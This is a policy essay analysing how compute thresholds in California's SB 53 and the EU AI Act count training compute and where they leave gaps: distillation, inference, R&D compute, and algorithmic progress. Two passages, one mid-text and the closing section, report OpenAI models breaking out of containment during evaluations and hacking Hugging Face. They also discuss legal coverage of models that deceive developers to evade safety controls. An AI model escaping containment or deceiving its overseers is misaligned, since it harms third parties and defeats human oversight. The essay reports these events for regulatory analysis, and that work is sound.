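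| What counts | Student's total | California (more than 10^26) | EU (more than 10^25) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The student's training | 10^25 | Below | Exactly at the threshold, so not above it |
| The student's training and the teacher's writing | 1.3 × 10^25 | Below | Above |
| The student's training and the teacher's training | 2.1 × 10^26 | Above | Above |

The most natural reading of California's text is the top row, because training a new model on a teacher's outputs doesn't modify the teacher. The company is still a frontier developer because it trained the teacher, but the student is not a frontier model. If the company had used someone else's teacher, SB 53 would not cover the company.

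The middle row follows the EU guidelines, assuming the teacher's text is private. The guidelines exclude the operations used to train the teacher but include those used to generate the text, which in this example put the student over the threshold.

A student model distilled from the provider's own teacher model may be covered for another reason. The guidelines mention distillation among the techniques that make it hard to tell where one model ends and another begins, and they treat a provider's later development of a model as part of the same model. If the student is only a later stage of the teacher, it poses systemic risk whenever the teacher does. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), a post on the legal blog Technology's Legal Edge, reads the guidelines similarly, attributing the original model's compute to its smaller variants.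 That reading is hard to reconcile with the annex, which expressly excludes the parent's training compute, so a court may have to decide.

### Gaps and proposed repairs

*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) describes four ways to make a model more capable without a matching rise in the compute that counts toward its total: fine-tuning, reusing models, expanding models, and using more computation for inference. Pistillo and Villalobos wrote while US Executive Order 14110 was still in force, but their proposals could also apply to the state laws that use the same threshold.

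One proposal would count fine-tuning once it exceeds 15% of the original training compute. This figure comes from a scaling law in which loss is inversely proportional to compute raised to the power of 0.15. Under that law, about 14.4% more compute cuts loss by 2%, which the proposal treats as the smallest detectable improvement. A minimum would spare regulators from tracking tens of thousands of small adaptations, but a small amount of well-chosen training can greatly improve a single ability. Erben and colleagues cite a small model whose score on a test of school mathematics rose from 45% to 68% with roughly 2% more compute. SB 53 avoids this problem by setting no minimum, but developers must track every later change.

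Model reuse, in which earlier systems help to train a new one, includes distillation and two related techniques for reinforcement learning. In distillation, a "student" model learns from the outputs of a "teacher" model. One of the two repairs that Pistillo and Villalobos offer is a law covering every student whose teacher is above the threshold, even if the company never released the teacher. But a company that distils a downloaded model may not know how much compute its maker used, or whether that model had learned from another one. A regulator would have to trace the whole chain, possibly through several countries. Web text can also contain unlabelled model outputs. And the rule sets no lower limit for students, so it would cover even a tiny student of a frontier model.

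Their alternative is to make the threshold ten times lower for models that rely on reuse, reducing it to 10^25 in the United States and 10^24 in the EU. Regulators then wouldn't have to measure the teacher's compute, though they would still need to know that a teacher was used. The tenfold figure is also doubtful. For distillation, it comes largely from students that are much smaller than their teachers, which isn't the same as reaching equal performance with a tenth of the compute. In the direct comparison that Pistillo and Villalobos reproduce, the best distilled models matched ordinary ones with 60% less compute, a 2.5-fold reduction.

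Model expansion means adding new parameters to a trained model and continuing to train it. In published experiments, it used 20% to 76% less compute than training from scratch. Pistillo and Villalobos suggest a US threshold for expanded models of 5 × 10^25 operations, or 2 × 10^25 for a more cautious rule. Because the savings vary so much between techniques, any single threshold will be wrong for many models. The EU's rule on reused parameters already adds the original model's compute to the total, but does not adjust for the savings.

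One proposal for counting inference is to convert unusually heavy computation per request into an equivalent amount of training computation. Under its rule of thumb, a model trained with 10^24 operations that uses a thousand times the normal computation per request would count as a 10^26-operation model. But developers and customers can change how much computation a request gets after training has ended, so the same model could be above the threshold for one task and below it for the next. The exchange rate also differs for mathematics and programming.

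### Who can check a total

Developers rarely publish their totals. In the EU, a provider whose model crosses the threshold must give the Commission an estimate to two significant figures and describe how it calculated it. The Commission can then ask for the inputs and compare the estimates from the two methods, or add a third estimate from energy use. Erben and colleagues suggest treating a discrepancy of more than ten times as evidence of a breach. This comparison would catch careless reports, but not a developer that falsifies all its inputs consistently, because the regulator has no direct access to the hardware.

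So far the Commission's AI Office has supervised mainly through technical discussions with companies and keeps its formal powers for cases where those fail, according to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*.

A cloud company's records give an upper limit on a customer's training compute. But the company can't easily tell which operations went into a reward model, a failed experiment or private synthetic data, so it can't apply the EU's counting rules by itself. A developer can also spread its work across several cloud companies or own its data centres. About 75% of data centres are outside Europe, which limits what the Commission can demand from their operators.

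Researchers without access to company records have to estimate a model's training compute, either from its size and the amount of training data or from the number of chips and the length of the run. In earlier research that Erben and colleagues cite, the two methods differed by at most a factor of two, even when some inputs had to be guessed. Both methods can share the same mistake, though, and the error is probably larger for models whose makers disclose almost nothing. The chip-based method also depends on utilisation, the share of the chips' peak speed that training achieves. Utilisation typically ranges from 20% to 60% in language-model training, so an estimate made without knowing it has a threefold range. If the researcher also doesn't know whether the chips used 8-bit or 16-bit numbers, the range doubles to sixfold.

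Even if an outside estimate of 8 × 10^25 is off by at most a factor of two, the true total could be anywhere from 4 × 10^25 to 1.6 × 10^26, so we can't tell from it whether California's law covers the model. An estimate of 5 × 10^26 would be enough to tell that the law does, because even half that figure is above the law's threshold.

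## When the computing capacity exists before the training run

### From construction to release

A frontier model takes years to reach the public, and construction accounts for most of that time. In November 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the largest American sites take between 1 and 3.6 years to go from the start of construction to a gigawatt of power. Installing the chips adds little time. CoreWeave, a cloud company, took about three months to put delivered chips into paid use in early 2025 and only weeks by the end of that year, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

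Developers then do smaller experimental training runs to help them choose between designs before starting the large pre-training run. Pre-training lasted 15 days for GPT-3 and 95 days for GPT-4, according to the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. Epoch AI estimates 90 to 165 days for GPT-4.5. Post-training and internal use come after pre-training. Because developers use the compute for a model several months before its release, Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, matched companies' spending to the models they released a quarter later.

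| Stage | Typical length | EU duties that begin | California duties that begin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site and power | 1 to 3.6 years to reach a gigawatt | None | None |
| Chip installation | Weeks to three months | None | None |
| Experiments | No fixed length | None, unless the company already knows a model will cross 10^25 | Probably none |
| Large pre-training run | Two weeks to five months | Estimate compute before the start and notify the Commission; safety duties once the model crosses | Company becomes a "frontier developer" at the start if it intends to pass 10^26 |
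| Post-training and internal use | Several months together | No new duty, but the count continues | Periodic summaries of the risks of internal use |
| Release | – | Documentation and a public summary of training data | Transparency report |

In the EU, the duty to notify can begin before training does. The European Commission's *Article 52* gives a provider at most two weeks to notify after its model meets the threshold or after "it becomes known that it will be met". The Commission tells providers to estimate total training compute before the large pre-training run, since they have allocated the hardware by then. A provider whose estimate is below 10^25 FLOP must keep tracking the compute it actually uses. The safety duties, such as evaluating the model and protecting it from theft, begin only when the model crosses the threshold.

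California's SB 53 can also apply before a model reaches the threshold, because its definition includes compute the developer intends to use. The wording reproduced by the California Department of Technology is unclear on whether a small experiment for a planned frontier model already counts as initiating its training. More importantly, SB 53 doesn't require developers to announce a training run. A company's legal status changes on the first day of training, but the state may learn of the model only from a summary of internal-use risks, an incident report or the model's release.

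### The argument from capacity

The case against run-level thresholds in these conditions has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Companies commit to computing capacity long before they define a particular training run.
2. Once the capacity is working, a run can cross a legal threshold within days or weeks.
3. The same capacity can support frontier work that never takes the form of one large run.
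4. So a run-level threshold gives regulators little warning, and it can miss the work altogether.

The conclusion contains two complaints, too little warning and outright omission. The evidence for omission is stronger.

### Capacity first, runs later

Anthropic's IPO filing is the best recent evidence of how early a developer commits to computing capacity. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, the company buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, and the deals named in the filing total roughly $800 billion. Its agreement with Google runs to July 2033 and its agreement with Amazon to April 2036. It can end either agreement early only if the partner seriously breaches it. Some chips will arrive as late as 2031, and Anthropic is very unlikely to have decided which models to train on them. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals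 about its soaring revenues* reports that the company has to book much of its capacity before it knows how much its customers will use.

Training runs are easier to reschedule than computing capacity. Anthropic postponed pre-training of its next flagship model from November 2026 to January 2027 to improve its safety and control systems, according to InfoCity's *Anthropic поставил на паузу обучение новой модели Claude из-за риска бесконтрольного саморазвития* (2026), a Russian-language news report. SpaceXAI was still due in December to finish delivering the capacity that Anthropic rents from it for about $3.1 billion a month.

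This weakens an assumption behind the EU's early notification. According to the AI Act's preamble, providers know their total training compute in advance because training requires "the upfront allocation of compute resources". But Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, reports in notes on Anthropic's investor video that the company manages its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads" and trains and serves its Claude models on the same four families of chips. A company like this can schedule hardware for a training run late and change the allocation afterwards. A large run still has to be planned, because it needs months of work on data and design, but a purchase of chips no longer shows that a run is planned.

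Some commitments are flexible. Anthropic buys extra computing time at short notice, usually at a higher price, when demand exceeds its capacity. It can also leave the SpaceXAI deal on 90 days' notice once the initial periods end in early 2027. These exceptions are small compared with the long contracts, so the first premise holds, at least for Anthropic.

### How much warning a threshold gives

Crossing a threshold quickly is not in itself a problem. What a regulator needs is lead time, the time between its first notice of a development and the moment the risk can arise. If that moment is the end of training and the company reports at once, lead time depends on the run's total as well as the cluster's speed:

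- lead time from the crossing = (run total − threshold) ÷ operations per second
- lead time from the start of training = run total ÷ operations per second

The table applies this to the 10^26 threshold for a cluster of 100,000 H100s and a site the size of Colossus 2, both at 40% utilisation.

| Run total (FLOP) | Hardware (H100-equivalents) | Lead time from the crossing | Lead time from the start |
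|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 × 10^26 | 100,000 | 2.9 days | 32 days |
| 1.1 × 10^26 | 1,475,000 | 4.7 hours | 2.2 days |
| 5 × 10^26 | 100,000 | 116 days | 145 days |
| 5 × 10^26 | 1,475,000 | 7.8 days | 9.8 days |

On the slower hardware, a run that goes far past the threshold crosses it early and leaves the regulator plenty of time. On the faster hardware, even a duty that begins on the first day of training gives the regulator less than ten days. The second premise is therefore true, but it shortens the warning only if developers use faster hardware to finish sooner. In the past they mostly used it to train bigger models, which is why GPT-4's run took over six times as long as GPT-3's. The Institute for Progress calculates that a run is wasteful only if it lasts more than about 14 months, because the developer would then have done better to wait for improved chips and methods.

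The end of training is also the right moment to measure from, because a model can do damage before a duty that begins at release would apply. Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls* reports that in July 2026 OpenAI's models broke out of containment during internal evaluations and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

Duties tied to planned runs recover some of the lost time, but less than their wording suggests. At 40% utilisation, 21,000 H100s can perform 10^25 operations in the two weeks that the EU allows for notification, and 207,000 can perform 10^26. A provider that settled its plans on the day training began could therefore cross the threshold before notifying the Commission and still meet the two-week deadline, although the Act also requires notice "without delay". Plans can also change. If a company with a million H100s honestly plans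 a run of 9 × 10^25 operations and then decides to keep going, it passes California's threshold about seven hours after the planned finish.

Enforcement also depends on the company's internal records. In 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have required companies to report on planned activities. Such requirements work well for very large runs, which take months to prepare, but they add nothing for a model that its developer always meant to keep below the threshold.

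A compulsory wait after training would give a warning period that doesn't shrink as hardware gets faster. Anthropic already waits 14 days before it uses a new model to speed up its own development, InfoCity reports, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants American law to require pauses of 60 to 90 days between generations of models. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief scientist, proposes a similar delay before a frontier model helps to build its successor, according to *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese technology news report from IT之家. A wait that covers only development work would not prevent an accident during testing, like the one at Hugging Face. Lawmakers would also have to decide which models must wait, and if they set the threshold at 10^26 operations, models trained with less compute would again be exempt.

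### 140 models below the threshold

Consider a company with one million H100-equivalents, each with a peak of 10^15 operations per second. At 40% utilisation, a year's work comes to:

10^6 × 10^15 × 0.40 × (3.15 × 10^7 seconds) ≈ 1.26 × 10^28 operations

That is 126 times the threshold in California's SB 53. It is also enough to train 140 models at 9 × 10^25 operations each, or one every 2.6 days. None of them would be a frontier model under SB 53, and the company would not be a frontier developer. The EU's lower threshold would cover all 140, but the same hardware could instead train 1,400 models at 9 × 10^24 operations each, just below that threshold.

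The number falls to 88 at 25% utilisation and rises to 280 with 8-bit arithmetic at the original 40%. The count is also valid only if the models are separate, because a developer that keeps training one of them or merges several may have to add their training-compute totals.

Nobody has a good reason to train 140 models of nearly the same size, so the example shows only what the law permits. But a less extreme version has already happened. On December 4, 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used less than 10^26 operations (IT之家, *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*). A leading developer's account of its own models therefore supports the third premise.

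Defenders of run-level thresholds can reply that the largest runs still need large clusters and will still cross the threshold. The Institute for Progress's figures support this. GPT-4 took about 70 times as much compute as GPT-3 on a cluster only six times as fast, because the run was longer and used the chips more efficiently, but developers can't keep making such gains for long. Even a 14-month run at perfect utilisation would reduce the cluster speed they need by a factor of only about 11, which the institute equates to 18 months of growth in training compute.

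Training runs may also get bigger. GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5, but Epoch AI thought this was probably an exception, since computing capacity was growing relative to the size of runs. In 2025, Epoch projected that if past trends continued, the largest run in 2027 could use 2.5 million H100-equivalents.

The reply holds for those runs, which any current threshold would catch. But 10^26 operations no longer require a large cluster. About 6,800 H100s, less than 1% of the hardware in the example, can perform them in 14 months. The reply also doesn't cover frontier models whose developers never needed a run of that size.

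### How developers divide their compute

The final training run that produces a released model takes up a small part of a developer's computing budget. Epoch AI estimates that in 2024 OpenAI spent $5 billion on compute for research and development (R&D) and $1.8 billion on inference. About $500 million of the R&D money went to the final runs of released models. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data, basic research and models that OpenAI never released.

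These figures come from investor documents in which the last quarter of 2024 was a projection, and Epoch AI had to guess how OpenAI spread some research costs over several years. The figures also leave out what Microsoft spent running OpenAI's models in its own products. Denain and Wu later found the same general pattern at two much smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, which disclosed their R&D spending in stock-market documents.

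| Company and period | R&D compute | Serving customers | Final runs as a share of R&D compute | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | $1.8 billion | 9.6% | Denain and Wu; Epoch AI |
| Z.ai, July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | – | 12.3% | Denain and Wu |
| MiniMax, October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | – | 22.6% | Denain and Wu |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | Unknown | Epoch AI |
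| Anthropic, January to June 2026 | At least $5.9 billion | $2.4 billion | Unknown | Tom's Hardware |

MiniMax's higher share depends heavily on a guess about one family of video models. Without that family, the share falls to about 12%, close to Z.ai's. Denain and Wu also warn against treating shares of spending as shares of operations. Experiments leave chips idle more often than a final run does, so final runs probably account for a larger share of operations than of spending.

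According to Anthropic's filing, at least 66% of its compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to training, research and its own use of Claude. At most 27% went to serving paying customers, down from 44% a year earlier. Customers wanted more than Anthropic could supply, so it might choose a different split if it had enough chips. Its spending has also grown since then. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts its spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter alone, more than in the whole first half.

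These shares allow a more realistic estimate for the company with a million H100s. If it devotes two thirds of its compute to R&D, like Anthropic, and a tenth of that to final runs, like OpenAI in 2024, it has about 8.4 × 10^26 operations a year for final runs. That is enough for nine models at 9 × 10^25 operations each, rather than 140. The remaining R&D compute is about 7.6 × 10^27 operations, 76 times California's threshold, and much of it would not count toward any model's total. This estimate is very rough, since it combines figures from two companies and assumes that shares of spending match shares of operations.

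The law ignores most of this work, but it still covers any resulting model above the threshold, and a regulator would learn little more about that model by counting every failed attempt. The omission matters more when the target is the developer. Denain and Wu point out that a competitor who learns what worked could reproduce a frontier model for a fraction of the original cost. The original developer and the competitor might then report the same training compute, although only the original developer did the research that advanced the frontier.

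### Compute for automated AI research

AI companies increasingly use their own models to write code, run experiments and analyse the results. This is inference, so it adds nothing to any model's training-compute total unless the outputs become training data. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, was doubling roughly every month. That rate can't last long, since it would multiply spending by about 4,000 in a year. Transformer reported that OpenAI planned to use about eight times as much effective compute for its automated research "intern" as the Chinese developer DeepSeek had in total.

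Evidence also suggests that this work speeds up development. METR, which evaluates AI models, investigated Anthropic with unusually deep access. It concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that research done by AI probably accounted for most of the increase. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes these findings in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* and notes that the acceleration is clear only when the comparison includes models Anthropic had not released.

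Neither company has published how many operations its automated research takes. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* guesses that the leading company will spend only 5–10% of its compute on running its AI researchers, but 35% on their experiments and 20% on synthetic data. If that is roughly right, most of the compute for automated research will look like ordinary experiments, and a regulator won't be able to identify it by measuring inference alone.

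Whether the law applies to this work depends on which model does the research. If the model took more than 10^26 operations to train, its developer is already subject to SB 53, and a large developer has to report on the risks of internal use. If the model took less, and the company has trained no other model above that threshold, it doesn't have to report the work to the state. The EU AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities" before they go on the market. A company might therefore argue that a research model it never sells is outside the Act, however much compute it took to train.

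Fist, Khan and colleagues write in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* that no disclosure requirement covers the vast majority of information about automated AI research. They describe two federal bills that would change this in part. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would require confidential summaries of the risks of internal use, and reports of serious incidents within 72 hours, but it keeps the 10^26 threshold. The AI Incident Reporting Act, introduced in June 2026, would cover internal models that have shown, unprompted, that they can materially accelerate or automate AI research. That criterion is much more closely tied to automated research than a compute threshold is.

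### What capacity does not reveal

Looking at capacity instead wouldn't show what its owner intends, because computing capacity has many uses. According to Epoch AI, Google says that about half of its computing power for machine learning goes to its cloud business. By outside estimates, Meta in mid-2025 used about half of its computing power for frontier AI and half for the systems that choose posts and advertisements. The five developers with the most compute probably used less than half of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. A law that treated every large stock of chips as a frontier project would therefore cover many companies that have no such project.

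A regulator cannot tell from chips alone what a company is training, so computing capacity is no substitute for information about training runs. Capacity is more informative for companies whose main business is building frontier models. When such a company uses two thirds of its compute for R&D, its capacity is a fair guide to the scale of its research, though not to the timing or size of its next training run.

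Being able to switch chips between serving customers and training doesn't make a run-level threshold any better either. A company that serves customers on its chips today can train on them next month without buying anything. SpaceX's stock-market filing, which Willison quotes, describes training the company's own Grok 5 model at Colossus 2, where Anthropic also rents capacity. If the rental ends, SpaceXAI could also train its own models on the chips Anthropic rents now.

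## Models below the line with frontier capabilities

Sam McCandlish says Anthropic trained most of its 2026 Claude models, including some at the frontier, with less than 10^26 operations. If that is right, California's SB 53 misses the kind of model it was meant to cover. IT之家 reports that McCandlish also said some models had used far less than 10^26 and that outsiders generally overestimate how much compute Anthropic needs.

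It isn't hard to see why they would. An outsider might assume that Anthropic would train one model on all of Colossus 1, which it rents, at 40% utilisation for 95 days, as long as GPT-4's pre-training. For the site's 276,000 H100-equivalents, that gives:

276,000 × 10^15 × 0.40 × (8.2 × 10^6 seconds) ≈ 9 × 10^26 operations

Estimates based on hardware can therefore easily come out near 10^27. On McCandlish's account, that would be at least nine times too high for most of the year's Claude models. Both figures can be given in good faith, because a developer needs most of its chips to run experiments and serve customers.

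In IT之家's account of the disclosure, Anthropic names no models, gives no totals and doesn't explain how it counted. Anthropic sells models in several sizes, currently called Haiku, Sonnet, Opus and Fable, so "most models" could mean mostly the small ones, which nobody would expect to cross the line. The claim that some of the models advanced the frontier is much more important, but without names, nobody outside the company can compare those models with competitors' models.

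Whether a model falls below the line could depend entirely on which operations are counted. Suppose that pre-training took 5 × 10^25 operations and that the training steps of reinforcement learning took another 2 × 10^25, for a total of 7 × 10^25. If the developer trained on only one in ten of the model's attempts, producing all the attempts took about 6.7 × 10^25 more. Counting those operations brings the total to nearly 1.4 × 10^26, which puts the model over the line.

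McCandlish also had a policy to promote, because the disclosure supports the 10^25 threshold that Anthropic has recommended for large developers since June. But he expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, and he concedes that publishing the information hurts Anthropic competitively. The claim is probably true in substance, though it is evidence about only one developer. Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its peers, but it has no access to their figures.

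"Most" leaves room for at least one Claude model above 10^26, and one is enough to make Anthropic a frontier developer. California would then require the company to have a safety framework and protect whistleblowers. However, National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) explains that the transparency report is due before the release of a new frontier model. Anthropic could therefore release its most capable model without that report if the model had stayed below the line.

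### Better algorithms

McCandlish attributes much of the recent progress to better algorithms, meaning changes in a model's design, data or training procedure that produce the same ability with fewer operations. If the compute needed for a given ability falls by a constant factor each year, then:

compute needed after t years = compute needed today ÷ (yearly factor)^t

If the training compute needed for a given ability falls threefold each year, an ability that at first took 10^26 operations takes 10^26 ÷ 27, or about 3.7 × 10^24, three years later. The table compares this rate with two others.

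| Fall in compute needed | After one year | After two years | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halving every nine months | 4.0 × 10^25 | 1.6 × 10^25 | 6.3 × 10^24 |
| Threefold a year | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 3.7 × 10^24 |
| Ninefold a year | 1.1 × 10^25 | 1.2 × 10^24 | 1.4 × 10^23 |

The top row corresponds to the estimates in *The Role of Compute Thresholds*. The bottom row assumes that algorithms improve twice as fast as in the middle row, which squares the yearly factor to give ninefold. This rate is only illustrative, because METR's estimate of a doubled pace at Anthropic, which Mowshowitz quotes, covers progress from every source, not just algorithms.

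The 10^26 figure dates from October 2023, a little over three years ago. At either of the two slower rates, a developer could now match the abilities of a model trained with 10^26 operations and 2023 methods while using fewer than 10^25 operations, which is below even the EU's threshold.

Whether a fixed compute threshold still works depends on what legislators wanted it to cover. If they were worried about a particular ability, such as finding serious flaws in software, the threshold misses more models each year, even if no one tries to evade it, because developers need less compute to reach that ability. If they wanted to cover the frontier, greater efficiency alone doesn't make the threshold fail, because leading developers can use the compute they save to train still better models. Heim and Koessler expected the largest runs to grow about fourfold a year, and at that rate the frontier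 would have moved well past 10^26. McCandlish's disclosure suggests that this didn't happen for most models at one leading company.

### What OpenAI's loss figures add

The newest measurements of progress in pre-training come from OpenAI, which in November 2026 published the log-perplexity of its models since GPT-3.5. Log-perplexity is a form of loss. It averages how surprised a model is by each token of a text:

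log-perplexity = −(1/N) × Σ ln p(token i | the tokens before it)

Here N is the number of tokens and p is the probability that the model gave to the actual next token. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, puts GPT-3.5 at about 0.99 and GPT-4 at about 0.91. A later model, which began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, scored about 0.76. If these are natural logarithms, the typical probability given to the actual next token rose from 37% to 40% and then 47%. Those steps look small, but Pachocki stresses that nobody could predict which abilities would appear at which value.

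METR's *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) uses the figures to estimate the pace of change. It plots 13 models by release date and fits two straight lines, leaving OpenAI's newest internal model out of the fit. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast.

At the faster rate, the drop in one year is slightly larger than the gap between GPT-4 and the model that did the new mathematics. California reviews its definitions once a year, so a threshold that was reasonable at one review could be badly out of date by the next. This assumes the trend continues, but the faster rate is based on less than a year of releases.

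Whether the threshold captured the drop in loss also depends on how OpenAI achieved it. Much larger training runs would have crossed 10^26, but better methods at the same compute would have lowered the loss without triggering the threshold. METR's plot doesn't distinguish between these explanations, because OpenAI didn't publish the compute behind each model. Pachocki attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, without saying how much each contributed, and gives automation a smaller part.

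In *gw's Shortform*, the pseudonymous commenter gw (2026) offers a more ordinary explanation than a sudden change in the pace of research. OpenAI had failed to scale up pre-training for about two years. Its co-founder Greg Brockman described the model called Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. After that, on gw's reading, the company scaled up quickly with computing power it already had. gw presents this as the default hypothesis and doesn't claim to have proved it. It fits the timing well and would be fairly good news for a compute threshold, because at least part of the drop would then come from bigger runs.

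The measurement may be flawed. The test text is a small sample of OpenAI's own code. Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is an artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this but considers it possible. GPT-4o also splits text into tokens differently from GPT-4, which makes their per-token averages hard to compare.

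Converting loss into compute also leaves the question open, because an outsider could defend either of two very different estimates. Under the scaling law that Pistillo and Villalobos use, in which loss is proportional to compute to the power of −0.15, reducing loss from 0.91 to 0.76 takes about 3.3 times as much compute. But no model can predict text perfectly, so loss has a floor above zero, and OpenAI doesn't know where it is. If the floor were 0.5 and only the loss above it followed the same law, the same reduction would take about 21 times as much compute.

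The loss figures support only the conclusion that something in pre-training improved much faster in 2026 than the trend legislators could see when they chose their thresholds. How much of that improvement occurred below a fixed compute threshold is still unknown.

### More compute at inference

For most of the period that OpenAI's figures cover, its models improved for reasons that pre-training loss doesn't capture. Mowshowitz points out that, except in the larger GPT-4.5, the loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. Progress in those years came almost entirely from post-training and from reasoning models, which write out a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer.

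Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, uses this as an objection to limits based on loss. He compared loss with scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one number. IT之家 reports his figures for OpenAI's models:

| Model | Pre-training loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
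| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but their capability scores differ by 22 points. GPT-4.5 clearly has the lowest loss of the four models compared but scores below both reasoning models, so a limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before it stopped o3. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet show a milder version of the same pattern, with nearly equal losses and capability scores of 130, 133 and 140.

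In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) credits much of o3's gain to reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning is training, and California counts it toward its threshold, so a developer that uses enough compute for it will still cross the line. But the longer reasoning that the model learns to do is inference, which the developer or customer pays for again with every request and which never counts toward the model's training total. Kaplan's figures don't show how much of the gain would remain if o3 had to answer immediately.

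Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) fitted several kinds of curve to four measures of capability and tested how well each curve predicted data held back from the fitting. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, and Epoch AI found that reasoning models were driving it.

Repeated sampling is the simplest way to see how inference can replace training. Suppose a model solves a hard problem on 5% of its attempts, the attempts are independent, and a program can recognise a correct answer. The chance of at least one success in k attempts is:

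1 − (1 − 0.05)^k

A model that solves a problem in 5% of attempts has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 50 independent attempts. If the model has 100 billion parameters and writes 10,000 tokens per attempt, all 50 attempts take about 10^17 operations, a billionth of California's threshold. Doing this for a million problems would take 10^23 operations, still only a thousandth of the threshold. Adding inference to the training total would therefore make little difference under the law, although the user gets far more out of the same model.

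The method works only where checking an answer is much easier than finding it. This is true of formal proofs and of many software attacks, which can be tested by running them, but much less true of plans whose success depends on events in the world. Failures also tend to be related, since a model that misses a necessary idea on one attempt may miss it on all 50.

Regulators have so far not used inference to trigger obligations. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a survey published in September, compares how the EU AI Act, Biden's executive order and the UK's emerging code of practice treat inference, and finds that none of them attaches an obligation to it. The survey covers only these three, of which the executive order has been revoked and the UK code isn't law, and it omits California. California's SB 53 does cover inference by requiring companies to report on the risks of internal use,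 but this duty applies only to companies that train a model above 10^26 operations, so inference isn't a trigger there either.

Ansari goes further and suggests that an ability that takes 10^26 training operations in a model that answers in a single pass might take only 10^24 in one that reasons longer or samples repeatedly. He gives no measurement for this hundredfold saving, and it can't hold for every task. His explanation of why inference is hard to regulate is more convincing. A cloud company knows the few customers who book a large cluster for months, but requests to a finished model arrive in huge numbers, often from other programs. The developer, the company that runs the model and the user may also be three different parties.

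### Distillation

In ordinary pre-training, a model learns from each position in a text only which token came next. A teacher model can give a student model its probabilities for all the possible next tokens, or write worked solutions of a kind that is rare on the web. The student then learns more from each operation, and most laws don't count the compute used to train the teacher toward the student's total.

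The measured savings are useful but limited. The 60% reduction in the comparison that Pistillo and Villalobos reproduce would cut a model's training compute from 2 × 10^26 operations to 8 × 10^25, which is outside California's definition. A model that would otherwise need 10^27 operations would still be well above the line.

Distillation may explain part of what McCandlish disclosed. *Exploring Claude/GPT Knowledge Cutoffs*, an outsider's blog post, says laboratories often distill one finished model into smaller models in the same family, and gives Claude as an example. It also tested the models with multiple-choice questions about dated events to find when each one's knowledge ends. The knowledge of the Claude Opus models from 4.7 onwards appears to end at the same time, around late December 2025, which suggests that they share one pre-training run.

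The author describes all of this as estimation, and it is weak evidence. But if it is roughly right, the Claude models of 2026 came from only a few separate successful training runs below 10^26 FLOP, and the small ones got some of their ability from a larger model. Anthropic could clear this up by publishing which models came from the same training run.

Distillation is better at spreading frontier abilities than at creating them, because someone has to train a capable teacher model first. The gap in California's SB 53 is therefore widest for a company that distills another developer's model, since that company can come close to the frontier without having any duties under the law.

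### The Hugging Face incident and California's review

McCandlish, of Anthropic, cites the July break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models as an argument against the present threshold. He wrote that relying on 10^26 alone had left the incident outside regulation. He may well be right, but Anthropic can't see how much compute OpenAI used, so he doesn't know this first-hand.

Another limit in SB 53 could have produced the same result. A developer must report a loss of control over a frontier model if it leads to death or bodily injury, and nobody was hurt at Hugging Face. Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) describes the problem as a high bar for reportable incidents and doesn't mention compute. The law also covers a frontier model that deceives its developer to get around safety controls. This provision might apply to a model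 that breaks out of a test, and it is the one for which the model's training compute would matter most.

Lowering the compute threshold would not have made the incident reportable if it did not meet the bar for harm. Widening the definition of an incident would not have helped either if the model was trained with too little compute and the definition still referred to frontier models. A legislator who wants to hear about the next such incident therefore has to change both the threshold and the definition.

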